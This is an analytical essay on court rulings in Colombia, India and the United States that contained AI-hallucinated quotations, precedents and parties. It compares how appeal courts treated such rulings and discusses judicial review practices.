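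A model could plausibly have produced the quotation, but people can make the same kind of error. A clerk might copy a passage from another court's order without opening the original, or put quotation marks around his own summary. The chamber did not ask for drafts, search records or an explanation of where the words came from.

The chamber did not need to know this to decide the case. Courts must give reasons, and the chamber found that the Sincelejo tribunal's conclusion rested entirely on two quotations that did not exist. Padilla's ruling, by contrast, could stand without ChatGPT's passages. The chamber's reading is perhaps a little harsh, because the idea that nobody can interrupt a period that has already ended is an argument of sorts even without a citation. But the tribunal had presented it as settled case law, and the creditor was entitled to know whether it was.

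The chamber cancelled the tribunal's order and gave the tribunal 48 hours to decide the appeal again. It did not require a ruling for the creditor, so the tribunal could still reach the same result if it found genuine support. The chamber also told the judiciary's council and the judicial training school to circulate the ruling, but it imposed no penalty. In February 2026, the same chamber sanctioned a lawyer who had filed non-existent legal material generated with AI, according to El Cronista's report on order AC739-2026. The two cases are not fully comparable, because Colombia has a separate commission to discipline judges. That commission issued a decision on 13 May 2026 about the support tasks for which courts may use AI, according to *Corte Constitucional fija límites al uso de la inteligencia artificial* (Ceballos, 2026).

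### The Cali draft and the Sincelejo order on the four questions

Both courts could have checked the material they had. The Cali judge had presided over the trial, and the draft contained both the testimony and the model's comments on it. Comparing them would have taken her hours. In Sincelejo the check would have taken minutes, since the chamber did it with a public database of its own rulings. Neither court seems to have checked. The chatbot's thanks and offer of further help were still in the Cali draft when the defence opened it, and anyone who had read that page carefully would have removed them. However, the judge had not yet issued the ruling and might have caught them later.

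It is harder to tell whether the judges formed their own views. In the Cali case, the Supreme Court inferred that the judge had formed her view too soon, while her own account implies that she had not yet formed a view on the draft. Neither would be a good basis for signing it. In the Sincelejo case, the tribunal applied a rule to the dates in the file, which took some thought, but it took that rule, which decided the appeal, from a sentence it had not verified.

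These judges were all legally free to reject the text in front of them. The Cali judges stressed this, and they were right that an unissued draft binds nobody. But to acquit, the trial judge would have had to discard a complete assessment of the evidence and write another. She lost charge of the case before giving a verdict, so nobody can know whether the defence's arguments would have persuaded her. It is unknown whether the Sincelejo tribunal worked from a machine's draft or wrote the false quotation into its own, so it is unclear whether it faced the same difficulty.

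The weakest part of oversight in both cases was others' ability to see later what a model had contributed. The guidelines require judges to state where and how they used AI, but the Cali draft came to light only because a clerk uploaded the wrong file, and the model's role in it was discovered only because somebody had left the chatbot's pleasantries in the text. Without those two mistakes, the defendant would have received a conviction containing a page on the child's credibility, with no indication of who or what had assessed it.

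The Sincelejo creditor could see the quotations, but according to the ruling's summary of her complaint, she argued that her request had come first and did not allege that the quotations were false. The problem was discovered because the judges who heard her tutela belonged to the chamber that had supposedly written the words, and they looked them up. They could establish only that the words were missing from the cited rulings, and the order did not indicate where the tribunal had found them.

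## India, 2025–2026: rulings that relied on invented precedents

Colombia's Supreme Court cancelled the Sincelejo order because its only support was two false quotations. Indian courts have faced a harder problem, where a judge cites precedents that do not exist but may still have the law right. In January 2026, a state high court let such an order stand. In July, the Supreme Court of India held that a ruling must be set aside if the judge used any invented precedent in reaching it.

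### Four precedents in a land dispute

The Andhra Pradesh High Court's *Civil Revision Petition No. 2487 of 2025* arose from a 2019 lawsuit over land in the city of Vijayawada. In December 2024 the High Court told the trial court to appoint an advocate commissioner, a lawyer who inspects a site and reports to the judge. The commissioner was to work with an official surveyor to find out whether the disputed land lay within a property that one defendant had bought under a 1989 deed. After the commissioner reported in July 2025, the defendants asked the trial judge to strike out the report. They said the commissioner had colluded with the plaintiffs and had not used a surveyor.

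The judge refused on 19 August 2025. She held that a commissioner's report is one piece of evidence, to be weighed with the rest at trial, and that the defendants had merely asserted collusion, which they could pursue there by cross-examination. She cited four precedents: *Subramani v. M. Natarajan*, *Chidambaram Pillai v. SAL Ramasamy*, *Lakshmi Devi v. K. Prabha* and *Gajanan v. Ramdas*. The higher courts reproduce the reference for *Chidambaram Pillai* with the year given as 1071. The defendants' lawyer could not find any of the four cases, by reference or by the parties' names.

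In September the High Court asked the judge to explain. She reported that she had used an AI tool for the first time and had included the four references it displayed because she believed they were genuine. She looked for them in law journals and official databases only after the High Court's request, and found nothing. She wrote that she had not meant to misrepresent anything and would be more careful in future. The High Court accepted her report. It did not say in its ruling whether the tool had also supplied the legal rule that the four cases were supposed to support, so it is unclear how much of the reasoning was hers.

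On 21 January 2026 the High Court dismissed the defendants' challenge. It held that non-existent citations do not invalidate an order if the judge stated the correct law and applied it correctly to the facts. A higher court should intervene, it said, only if relying on the AI's material led the judge to get the law or its application wrong. Applying this test, the High Court found real legal support for the order. India's code of civil procedure makes a commissioner's report evidence in the case and lets the parties question the commissioner in court. Two Supreme Court decisions, reported in 1984 and 2022, let the court decide how much weight to give the report.

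The High Court was probably right about the general rule. But real precedents have limits that an invented one may lack. The High Court also quoted a 1977 decision that a commissioner's report shows only what the commissioner saw on the site and "can never prove title or possession". That is narrower than the trial judge's view that the report counts like any other evidence, and the difference could matter in a land dispute. The High Court did not discuss this difference.

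Its analysis also never returned to the missing surveyor, although the High Court had ordered a surveyor's help. The trial judge had found no concrete evidence that the commissioner intentionally violated the High Court's directions, but that finding does not settle whether a surveyor was present. The code allows a court dissatisfied with a commissioner's work to order further inquiry. So the trial judge may have stated the law correctly without properly answering the defendants' best point.

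### "Not an error in the decision making"

The defendants went to the Supreme Court of India, where Justices PS Narasimha and Alok Aradhe heard them on 27 February 2026 and issued a short interim order, *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao* (2026). The judges wrote that the case concerned them because of the process of adjudication, not the decision on the merits. They declared that relying on fake judgments is "not an error in the decision making" but misconduct, and that "legal consequence shall follow".

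They did not say what the consequence would be, or for whom. For now, they barred the trial court from acting on the commissioner's report. They also asked for the views of the government's two senior law officers and the Bar Council of India, which regulates lawyers, and appointed a senior lawyer to assist the Court.

This doesn't quite answer the High Court. An appeal court can overlook an error that made no difference, but a correct result does not excuse misconduct, which concerns how a judge behaved. The February order left open whether a decision that the law supports must be set aside if the judge behaved badly in reaching it. Sindoora VNL, a lawyer for the defendants, told Pandit and Zaffar (2026), in *Inside India's courts, AI's growing role sparks concern*, "Now we have to see how far they are willing to take it."

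Shrivastava (2026), in *Use Of AI-Generated Fake Judgments*, reports that on 5 May the judges asked the Bar Council to form a committee of experts but made no formal order. They also asked who is responsible when research on the judge's side produces a non-existent case. That question fits the facts better than the committee does, since the Bar Council has no obvious role when a judge makes the mistake. Shrivastava attributes the four citations to a litigant, but the trial judge said she got them from the AI tool. The Court adjourned the case to 26 May and appears not to have issued a final ruling since.

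### Six authorities in an insolvency case

On 2 July 2026, the same two judges settled the open question in another case, the Supreme Court of India's *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026). Essel Infraprojects had guaranteed another company's loans from the bank. When the borrower defaulted, the bank asked an insolvency tribunal in Mumbai to open proceedings against Essel. The tribunal agreed on 28 August 2024 in a 22-page order, the National Company Law Tribunal's *Jammu and Kashmir Bank Limited v. Essel Infraprojects Limited* (2024). It appointed an insolvency professional and declared a moratorium.

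The tribunal relied on six authorities. When the case reached the Supreme Court, the judges looked up each of them:

| Authority as the tribunal cited it | What the Supreme Court found |
|---|---|
| *State Bank of India v. Shree Ram Urban Infrastructure*, 2020 SCC OnLine SC 341 | The reference belongs to a real judgment with another name, *M. Subramaniam v. S. Janaki*; the quoted paragraph does not exist |
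| *Everest Kento Cylinders v. Union of India*, (2015) 2 SCC 1 | Correct citation; the quoted paragraph does not exist |
| *ICICI Bank v. Urban Infrastructure Real Estate*, (2019) 16 SCC 528 | Non-existent citation |
| *V.S. Dempo & Co. v. Reliance Communications*, (2021) 10 SCC 176 | Non-existent citation |
| *Canara Bank v. N.G. Subbaraya Setty*, (2018) 16 SCC 228 | Correct citation; the quoted paragraph does not exist |
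| *Sarbjit Singh v. Union Bank of India*, (2022) 7 SCC 464 | Non-existent citation |

Looking up the references would have exposed the *ICICI Bank*, *Dempo* and *Sarbjit Singh* citations within minutes. That check would not have caught *Everest Kento* and *Canara Bank*, because the cases are real and the references are correct. Somebody had to open the judgments and look for the words to discover that the paragraphs were invented.

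The bank said in an affidavit that its counsel had not cited these authorities and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. The bank had good reason to distance itself from them, but the judgment records nothing that contradicts its account. The Supreme Court treated the material as AI-generated, which is very likely right given the mixture of real references and made-up text, although the judgment contains no explanation from the tribunal and does not identify a tool. The Andhra Pradesh High Court had learned more by writing to the trial judge.

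### How the appeal tribunal missed them

Pooja Ramesh Singh, a director suspended because of the insolvency, appealed. She argued that a demerger and a later amalgamation had moved Essel's liabilities to another company. She also argued that the bank had given up the guarantee, because a renewed loan letter of November 2017 did not mention it.

The appeal tribunal dismissed her case on 11 September 2025. Its own reason was a clause stating that the guarantee would survive any absorption or amalgamation. It then described how the first tribunal had reached the same result, and listed all six authorities by name and reference. Nothing in the order suggests that anyone had tried to open them. The three non-existent cases now appeared in the orders of two tribunals.

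The Supreme Court's explanation was that courts and tribunals "implicitly trust lawyers" about the precedents they cite, and that verifying every one would be a hardship. But if the bank's affidavit is true, no lawyer had cited the invented precedents, and the appeal tribunal was trusting another tribunal. Judges understandably expect other judges to have read what they cite, but relying on that defeats the purpose of an appeal, since the authorities in the order were part of what the appeal tribunal had to review. Under *Helle v. Finland*, which does not bind India, such trust would not be enough on the essential issues.

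The Supreme Court's summary of Singh's arguments to the appeal tribunal does not mention false citations either. Her counsel, Madhavi Divan, raised them at the start of the Supreme Court hearing, almost two years after the order. In the Vijayawada case, the High Court dealt with the problem at once, apparently because the defendants' lawyer had searched for the precedents before the first challenge. Judges can correct an invented precedent on appeal, but they may never notice it unless a party points it out, and a party without a lawyer or a law database would struggle to do so.

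### What the Supreme Court decided in July

The Court cancelled both tribunals' decisions and sent the bank's application back to the first tribunal. It gave no opinion on whether the guarantee was still valid. It held that a decision that relies on hallucinated precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether the material had a direct or indirect bearing on it. Courts must set aside a decision if even "an iota of fake or hallucinated material" played a part in it.

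The Supreme Court's judgment does not mention the Vijayawada case, but the High Court's test can hardly still apply after it. That test would have required the Supreme Court to consider whether the insolvency tribunal was right about guarantees, but it did not. It compared invented precedents to methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984, because both cause harm before anyone notices.

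The Court was milder about judges' responsibility than it had been in February. It said that a lawyer who cites an invented precedent without verifying it commits misconduct, but it called a judge's reliance on one only "a serious lapse". It ordered the Bar Council to propose disciplinary rules for lawyers and made no similar order about judges or tribunal members, although nobody had shown that a lawyer was at fault in either case.

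If the 2024 order was literally "no decision", everything the insolvency professional did under it is in doubt. The Court probably did not mean this, because it also said that such decisions have to be "set aside", which implies that they stand until a court cancels them. It told the parties to keep things as they were until the tribunal ruled again.

### Does a correct result survive invented support?

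The High Court's position is attractive because appeals exist mainly to correct wrong outcomes, and a new hearing that ends in the same outcome wastes everybody's time. Pandit and Zaffar put the number of pending cases in India at about 55 million. Cancelling a ruling also hurts people who did nothing wrong. The Supreme Court asked the insolvency tribunal, the National Company Law Tribunal, to decide again within two weeks if possible. The tribunal pronounced its new order, *Jammu And Kashmir Bank Limited v. Essel Infraprojects Limited* (2026), on 24 August, four days short of two years after the first one, so whoever deserved to win had waited all that time for a lawful decision.

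The High Court's test works best when the law is settled, as it largely was on commissioners' reports. Where precedents conflict or don't cover the question, an appeal court has no settled answer to compare the order with, so it would have to decide the question itself and then credit the trial judge with getting it right. An invented precedent is also most likely to have made a difference in these cases, because a judge who is unsure of the law will rely on a case that seems to settle it.

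Another weakness concerns the duty to give reasons. The defendants in Vijayawada had a right to know in August 2025 why they had lost, but part of the explanation they received was false. Five months later, after they had paid for a challenge, the High Court cited real authority and ruled against them. The High Court's reasons were good, but they don't show that the trial judge had any basis for her statement of the law when she signed it, beyond what the tool displayed.

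The strict rule deals with both weaknesses by disregarding whether the result was right. Its best defence is that nobody can reliably reconstruct how an invented paragraph affected a judge's thinking. She may have made up her mind before she saw it, or she may have doubted the bank's case until she read that the Supreme Court had already decided the point, and she may not know which. A rule that depended on the answer would encourage every judge to say that the citation was an afterthought. The strict rule also gives judges a strong reason to check citations before they sign, whereas the High Court's approach led to a general warning and no consequence in the case.

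But the rule has drawbacks beyond delay. It penalizes the parties, usually the one who won, for the judge's carelessness. It also discourages judges from admitting that they used AI. Because the Court framed the rule around AI-generated material, a clerk's own misquotation would presumably go through the ordinary law of appeals, while the same words from a language model would get the ruling overturned, even though the harm to the losing party is the same. A judge who admitted to using a tool, as the judge in Vijayawada did, would lose an order that she might have saved by blaming her own bad notes.

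A better rule would treat discipline of the judge and the validity of the ruling as separate questions. A judge who relied on an unchecked precedent could face discipline even if the ruling got the law right. The ruling itself would be set aside unless its existing reasons, without the invented material, were enough to support the result and answer the losing side's main arguments. An appeal court could not supply missing reasons from its own research. Colombia's Constitutional Court treated Padilla's ruling similarly, and the rule would also explain why the Sincelejo order had to be set aside.

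Under this rule, the Vijayawada judge's ruling on collusion would probably stand, because the reason given needs little authority, but the ruling on the surveyor might not. The appeal tribunal's decision in the insolvency case is weaker than it looks. The clause it relied on mentions absorption and amalgamation but not demerger, and does not deal with Singh's argument about the 2017 letter, so the Supreme Court could probably have cancelled the decision on narrower grounds. The rule's disadvantage is that somebody has to do this analysis in every case, and two courts may disagree about what counts as enough.

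### One false citation among twenty sound ones

Suppose a judge orders a tenant to pay arrears and cites twenty-one precedents. Twenty are real and support the points she cites them for. The other does not exist, but three of the real ones already establish the point she cites it for. The order stands under both the High Court's test and the middle rule. If courts take the July judgment literally, the order is invalid because an iota of hallucinated material entered the process. The landlord must then argue the case again, and the judge can issue the same order without the invented citation.

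Such rulings would not be rare if judges left their drafts unchecked. If a model gets a share *p* of its citations wrong, and the errors are independent of one another, the chance of at least one false citation among twenty-one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^21

In a draft with 21 citations, the chance of at least one error is about 23% at the lowest rate that Liu and colleagues measured in ChatGPT models, 1.23%, and about 76% at GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57%. These figures are probably too high because real errors tend to cluster in difficult drafts, but they show that the strict rule, under which one mistake undoes a ruling, would fall heavily on courts that do not check. Its supporters could reasonably reply that this is intended, because it gives judges a reason to spend about an hour checking the 21 citations, at three minutes each.

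Courts would also have to distinguish invented citations from real ones that contain mistakes. The year 1071 in the Vijayawada order could be a typing error in a made-up reference, but the same error could just as easily occur in a real one. In an English case quoted by the Andhra Pradesh High Court, the solicitors' regulator listed about 27 authorities it could not locate, and the judge thought two of them were real. One had a misspelt name, and the litigant had attributed the other to the wrong court. Under the strict rule, a losing party would have a strong incentive to search a long ruling for such mistakes.

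The July judgment can be read more narrowly. The Court also described the forbidden decision as one "based on" fake material, and all six authorities it examined were defective, so it didn't need to decide what should happen to a ruling with a single flaw. A later bench could treat the word "iota" as emphasis. The words "direct or indirect bearing" make this reading difficult but not impossible, since a redundant citation may have no bearing on the decision.

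So far the Supreme Court of India seems to be extending its July ruling to other kinds of error. In *Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya v. Union of India* (September 2026), it found real cases cited for a principle they do not lay down. It called this an apparent AI hallucination and quoted the July judgment. But lawyers and judges misread real precedents all the time, and appeal courts routinely correct them. If a misreading automatically cancels a ruling whenever it came from a model, courts will need a way to tell where it came from, and they will rarely be able to do so from the text alone.

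### When every citation is real

The Court stated that its July judgment concerns only the use of fake material as precedent and has no bearing on "the rightful use of AI". The judgment would therefore not have affected the insolvency tribunal's order if all six authorities had been genuine and accurately quoted, even if a model had chosen them, weighed Singh's arguments and written the conclusion, and the members had signed without reading past the first page. The Court did not say whether signing an unread draft counts as rightful use.

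In the opening pages of the judgment, the Court seems most worried about judges delegating their thinking to AI. It wrote that AI offers an alternative to judges' own thinking, and warned that people find comfort in delegation. It called for "a human in the loop at every stage", meaning that a person must review what the AI produces before it takes effect. It left the details to regulations. Bakshi reports in *Supreme Court Publishes Draft Regulations On AI Use In Judiciary, Invites Feedback* (2026) that a draft of these would prohibit using AI to reach decisions.

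An invented precedent is good evidence that nobody checked the citation, but finding none is much weaker evidence that anybody examined the reasoning. A court could use software to check every case and quotation in its drafts against a database. The strict rule would then almost never apply, though judges might still be signing rulings they had not thought about. Automatic checks would be worth having, since they would have spared Singh and the bank a good deal of trouble, but they would also remove the clue that has exposed careless sign-offs.

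A tour operator that had booked 640 tickets with the airline Akasa Air sued it for lost profits, among other claims. In a pending appeal, *RFA(COMM) 284/2026* (2026), the airline told the Delhi High Court that the ruling against it must have been drafted with AI because the judgment attributes non-existent propositions of law to real cases. This is an allegation, and a hurried human could have made the same mistakes, but the mistakes give the airline something to show the appeal judges. If the judgment had described every case correctly, the airline could still have argued that the reasoning was poor, but it would have had no evidence that the judge had not done the reasoning.

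An appeal court could ask the judge in writing how she prepared the order, as the Andhra Pradesh High Court did. The trial judge answered frankly, but her answer depended on her honesty and memory. The High Court had a reason to ask only because a lawyer had searched for four cases and found none.

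## United States, 2025–2026: court orders issued with invented parties, quotations and cases

In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal trial judge in Mississippi, issued an order that named plaintiffs who had never sued and quoted words that were not in the law at issue. When the state's lawyers asked what had happened, he refused to explain. He explained the errors that October, after a senator had written to him. The trial judge in Vijayawada, by contrast, explained her false citations when the High Court asked for a report.

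Three days after Wingate's order, a federal judge in New Jersey withdrew a ruling because an intern had used ChatGPT on it. A few weeks earlier, an appeal court in Georgia had cancelled an order in a divorce case that relied on two invented precedents, though nobody has shown that the judge who issued it used AI.

### The restraining order in Mississippi

Mississippi's House Bill 1193, a 2025 law, restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public schools and universities. According to *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026), the law forbids compulsory diversity training, among other things, and a school that violates it twice can lose state funds. A group of teachers, students, parents and organisations sued in June 2025. On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate issued a temporary restraining order, which briefly blocks a law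 while the court considers the case more fully.

A law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool that answers questions in prose, on an early draft. The federal appeals court for the region, the Fifth Circuit, later recorded the errors in the order. Arrington describes them, as do Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*:

- It listed 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties, among them the Mississippi Library Association and the Black Student Union at Jackson State University.
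- It listed as defendants two officials, the commissioner of higher education and the state superintendent of education, whom the plaintiffs had not sued in those roles.
- It stated that three universities had already cancelled DEI programmes because of the law, with no evidence in the case file.
- It attributed four phrases to the law, including "critical race theory" and "institutional bias", that do not appear in it.
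- It cited declarations (sworn written statements) from four people who do not appear in the file and "may not even exist".

Unlike the invented precedents in India, these errors concern the case itself, and finding them didn't require a legal database. The complaint lists the parties, and the text of the law is public. But the inventions are plausible. A library association and a Black student union might well have joined this lawsuit, and many readers would expect a law like this one to contain "critical race theory". A model that writes likely text without checking it against the case file would tend to make these mistakes.

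The errors also mattered to the decision. An American court grants a restraining order only if the people asking for it show they will probably suffer harm the court cannot put right later. The cancelled programmes, and presumably the declarations, were meant to show that harm.

The state's lawyers pointed out the errors on 22 July. Wingate withdrew the order the next day, as ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation* reports. He replaced it with a corrected version backdated to 20 July, removed the original from the docket (the court's public case file), and gave no reason. On 28 July the state asked him to post both versions and explain. He refused on 1 August and blamed "clerical errors", according to ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*.

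Because of the backdating, anyone who looked up the order later would have found only one version, with the original date. The appeal judges could read the first version only because the state had attached a copy to a later motion. They wrote in their opinion that they were "grateful" and "lucky" that it did.

The corrected order still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, supposedly a 1974 decision of another federal appeals court. News From The States reported that Mississippi Today's reporters searched for the case that July and could not find it. Fifteen months later the Fifth Circuit confirmed that it does not exist. The state's lawyers may have missed the invented case at first. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* lists four complaints from their July motion, none of them about a non-existent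 precedent.

### The Senate inquiry

Charles Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, which oversees the federal courts. On 6 October 2025 he wrote to Wingate and to Julien Neals, the judge in New Jersey. He asked whether they or their staff had used generative AI on the rulings and whether anyone had entered non-public case information into it. He also asked them to restore the original rulings to the docket.

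Wingate answered through the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. According to Robinson, he wrote that the clerk had used Perplexity "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" and that the draft had reached the docket by mistake, without his chambers' standard review. He attributed this to "a lapse in human oversight".

This is hard to reconcile with his order of 1 August. "Clerical errors" suggests a misspelt name or a wrong date, not four apparently invented witnesses. Perhaps Wingate did not yet know that his clerk had used Perplexity, in which case he declared that no explanation was needed before he knew what had happened. If he did know, "clerical" was misleading, and the state would have had good reason to want the truth while it was deciding whether to appeal.

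Within weeks, the inquiry obtained what a party to the case had requested without success. A senator cannot compel a judge to change a ruling, so the inquiry relied on political pressure, which worked because the case concerned a divisive law and the errors had made national news. People in ordinary cases, such as a tenant whose eviction order cites an invented witness, cannot count on a senator to intervene.

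### What the Fifth Circuit decided, and how much of it concerned AI

In August 2025, before he explained the July order, Wingate issued another order in the case, a preliminary injunction that would have blocked parts of the law until a trial. In it he wrote that the law carried serious risks for free expression and academic freedom, according to Mississippi Free Press' *Mississippi's Ban on Diversity Programs in Public Schools Will Remain Blocked*. The state appealed in September.

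The Fifth Circuit heard oral argument in the appeal, *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, on 31 August 2026. Ten days earlier, its clerk had told the lawyers to be ready to argue whether another judge should take over because of the AI errors. *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban* (Vance and Bose, 2026) reports that Judge Jerry Smith asked Rob McDuff, the plaintiffs' lawyer, whether this was a serious matter. McDuff agreed it was, but said "it's not as if AI told Judge Wingate to grant" the restraining order.

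He may well be right. Nothing in Wingate's account suggests that the clerk asked Perplexity who should win, and a month later Wingate ruled for the same side again. But the second ruling is weak evidence of what he thought before the first, because a judge who has publicly blocked a law has a reason to stay consistent, whatever led him to block it.

According to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*, one of the appeal judges asked whether the panel could confidently find that made-up citations had not swayed the decision. If this were the test, any doubt would count against the order. It would be stricter than the Andhra Pradesh High Court's test and milder than the Supreme Court of India's "iota" rule. It would also be hard to pass, because only the judge who issued the order, and perhaps a clerk, would know what swayed the decision.

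On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit vacated (cancelled) the injunction and told the district's chief judge to reassign the case. Smith wrote that the proceedings were "a botch job, to say the least". The opinion does not decide whether the law is constitutional, but it gives the next judge ten pages of instructions on how to read the law and which legal rules to apply.

The Fifth Circuit vacated the August injunction on mixed grounds, not solely because a clerk had used AI. The fabrications that Robinson and Arrington describe were all in the two versions of the July restraining order. The panel also found that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedents. Appeal courts often vacate injunctions for legal errors, so this ground would probably have been enough even if nobody in Wingate's chambers had used Perplexity.

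The change of judge depended much more on the July order and how Wingate handled it. The Fifth Circuit calls reassignment an extraordinary power that it rarely uses, and the panel found that the case met both of the circuit's tests for it. Backdating the replacement and keeping the original from public view were Wingate's own acts, not software errors. If he had posted both versions on 23 July with a paragraph about the clerk, the state would have had a much weaker case for a new judge.

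The opinion was harsher about the legal errors. Smith wrote that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had ignored and manipulated the governing law, "apparently to satisfy a policy agenda". An AI mistake and a policy agenda are hard to reconcile as explanations. Errors in a draft that nobody checked are evidence of carelessness, but they reveal little about what the judge wanted. A judge who bends the law towards a result he favours is paying attention, and his use of a language model neither proves nor excuses the distortion. Wingate had admitted only that a clerk used Perplexity on the July draft, so the suggestion that a machine misread the precedents seems to be a guess or a joke.

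All three judges agreed on the outcome, but only two endorsed the reasoning, including this language. Judge Kurt Engelhardt joined Smith's opinion, while Judge Catharina Haynes agreed only with its last paragraph, which vacates the injunction, sends the case back and orders the reassignment.

The panel did not sanction Wingate. A federal appeal normally decides what happens to a ruling, and complaints about a judge's conduct follow a separate procedure. The teachers and students, however, lost an injunction that had protected them for more than a year, and they must now persuade a new judge, who has the panel's ten pages of instructions. If the panel was right about the precedents, they would have lost the injunction anyway. They could still ask the full Fifth Circuit to rehear the appeal.

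### The withdrawn ruling in New Jersey

Neals's June 2025 ruling concerned investors' claims against a biopharmaceutical company. The company's lawyers told him that he had attributed inaccurate quotations to the defendants, quoted passages from earlier decisions that did not contain them, and misreported the outcomes of some of those decisions. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the ruling described courts as having denied motions to dismiss when they had granted them.

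A motion to dismiss asks the court to throw out a claim before the parties exchange evidence. A case in which the court granted the motion usually helps later defendants, so wrongly reporting that the court denied it makes the case appear to support plaintiffs. As with the real cases in the Indian insolvency order, checking that the case exists would not expose the error. A clerk has to read to the end of the decision to find it.

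Neals withdrew the ruling on 23 July, the same day Wingate withdrew his. The first explanation came from a person familiar with the matter, who told the press that a temporary assistant had used an AI platform and that the chambers had inadvertently issued the opinion before its review process could catch the errors. Neals then confirmed to Grassley that his staff had used generative AI.

Neals and Wingate both changed their procedures, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Neals now has a written policy that forbids clerks and interns to use AI when drafting, and his opinions go through several levels of review. Wingate requires a second, independent review of every draft opinion, order and memo, and his staff must print every cited case and attach it to the final draft. The federal judiciary had meanwhile issued interim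 guidance that permits staff to experiment with AI.

Wingate's rule that cited cases be printed is a good way to catch invented ones. *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk* does not exist, so a clerk who tried to print it would have discovered the problem. But most of the errors in Wingate's July order were about parties, witnesses and the text of the law, which printed cases would not have exposed. Catching those errors depends on the second reviewer, who must compare the draft with the case file instead of checking only that it makes sense. The rule would help with errors like Neals's only if the reviewer read the printed decisions.

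A ban like Neals's could drive the use of AI into hiding, an objection Castañeda and colleagues raised in Colombia. If the judge then reads less carefully because he believes no model was involved, the ban could make errors harder to catch. A ban is still reasonable, since it removes most of the risk posed by people who follow instructions, but it would do nothing about text that arrives from outside the chambers.

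### Georgia: an order that a lawyer apparently wrote

Sufyan Esaam filed for divorce from Nimat Shahid in Georgia in April 2022. He notified her by publication, a procedure used when one party cannot find the other, and the court granted the divorce that July. In October 2023 she asked the court to reopen the case. She said that she had moved to Texas after they separated and that he had not tried hard enough to find her. The trial court held a hearing and refused. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reports that a DeKalb County judge signed the order in May 2024.

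The order relied on two precedents that do not exist. Watkins (2025), writing for Georgia's Court of Appeals in *Shahid v. Esaam*, noted that the order "purports to have been prepared" by Diana Lynch, the husband's lawyer. Lynch had already cited the same two cases in her written response to Shahid's request. None of the seven cases cited in that response seem to exist.

In many American state courts, a lawyer, often for the winning side, submits a proposed order, and the judge signs it with or without changes. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* (2025) notes how common this practice is. It saves judges a lot of typing, and a lawyer who has just argued the case knows it well. But the lawyer wants the order to survive an appeal, so her draft will contain the best reasons she can find for her client, whether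 or not those reasons persuaded the judge.

Lynch was responsible for checking the cases first. The judge then had two chances to catch the invented ones, when Lynch filed the response and when the order came up for signature. The judge may have decided the matter at the hearing, for good reasons, and treated the order as paperwork, but nobody can tell from the order.

The Court of Appeals thought that the irregularities in Lynch's filings suggested generative AI, but said that it could "only speculate" about her brief, and it made no finding about "who (or what)" had put the two cases into the order. It had no power to take evidence or settle disputed facts. One of its arguments for AI is poor. Of the 15 citations in Lynch's appeal brief, 11 (73%) were bad (seven cases that do not exist and four real ones that had nothing to do with the point). The court called this consistent with a general-purpose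 model, because researchers had found that such models hallucinate at least 75% of the time when asked about a court's core ruling. But that figure is the share of wrong answers to one type of question, not the share of bad citations in a brief, and Liu and colleagues measured a far lower share of bad citations in ChatGPT's legal drafts. The better evidence is that Lynch's filings contained so many non-existent cases with realistic volume and page numbers, which few people would bother to make up by hand.

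If a model produced the invented cases, the Georgia judge signed AI-generated text without using AI, and perhaps without suspecting that anyone had. A judge required to declare any use of AI could truthfully have declared none. Neals's ban applies to clerks and interns, so it would not have covered Lynch. Wingate's printing rule would have worked, because it applies to the draft whatever its origin. This is a good reason to write rules about checking drafts as well as about using AI tools.

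In her appeal, Shahid pointed out the two fake cases and argued that the order was void. Lynch did not reply to this. She dropped the two cases and cited four others for the same point. Two of these appear to be fictitious, and the other two are irrelevant. She also asked for her fees, citing another invented case.

The husband's stronger argument was that Shahid had not supplied a transcript of the hearing. Without one, Georgia's appeal courts normally presume that the trial court followed the law and do not review its findings of fact. The Court of Appeals held that the two fake cases rebutted that presumption. Because the order was defective on its face, the court could not meaningfully review the decision, so it vacated the order and told the trial court to hold a new hearing. It fined Lynch $2,500, the most the law allows, payable to Shahid. It said it was troubled by the trial court's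 order but did not criticise the judge by name.

This result is close to what the duty to give reasons requires, and it falls between the two Indian tests. The court asked whether the order gave it something to review. An uncomfortable consequence of the transcript rule is that if the proposed order had cited two real cases and described them accurately, the presumption would have held, and Shahid would probably have lost her appeal even if the judge had signed the order without reading it.

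### "A lapse in human oversight"

Wingate's defence was that the draft had skipped his chambers' usual review, and Neals's chambers gave much the same account. Both accounts may be true, but they also imply that the review works and that the only fault was failing to carry it out. The two incidents cannot show this, because an unreviewed draft provides no evidence of what a reviewer would have caught.

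Arrington writes that Wingate signed the July order. If so, the defence implies either that he signed a draft that had not been reviewed, or that his reading of it did not amount to a review. Alternatively, someone else in chambers may have issued it over his name. In any of these cases, the public could not tell from his signature whether a judge had examined the order, and had no other way to know.

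A rough calculation shows how much the defence asks us to believe. Let *s* be the share of flawed drafts that skip review, and *c* the share of the remaining flawed drafts that review catches. Among the flawed orders that a court actually issues, the share that skipped review is

*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *c*))

Suppose judges skip review for only 1% of drafts, and review catches 90% of the flawed drafts it covers. Then only about 9% of the flawed orders issued would have skipped review, and the rest would have passed it. For skipped drafts to make up even half of the flawed orders, review would have to catch about 99%. So if skipped review is the usual explanation for orders like these, either chambers review is nearly perfect or judges skip it fairly often.

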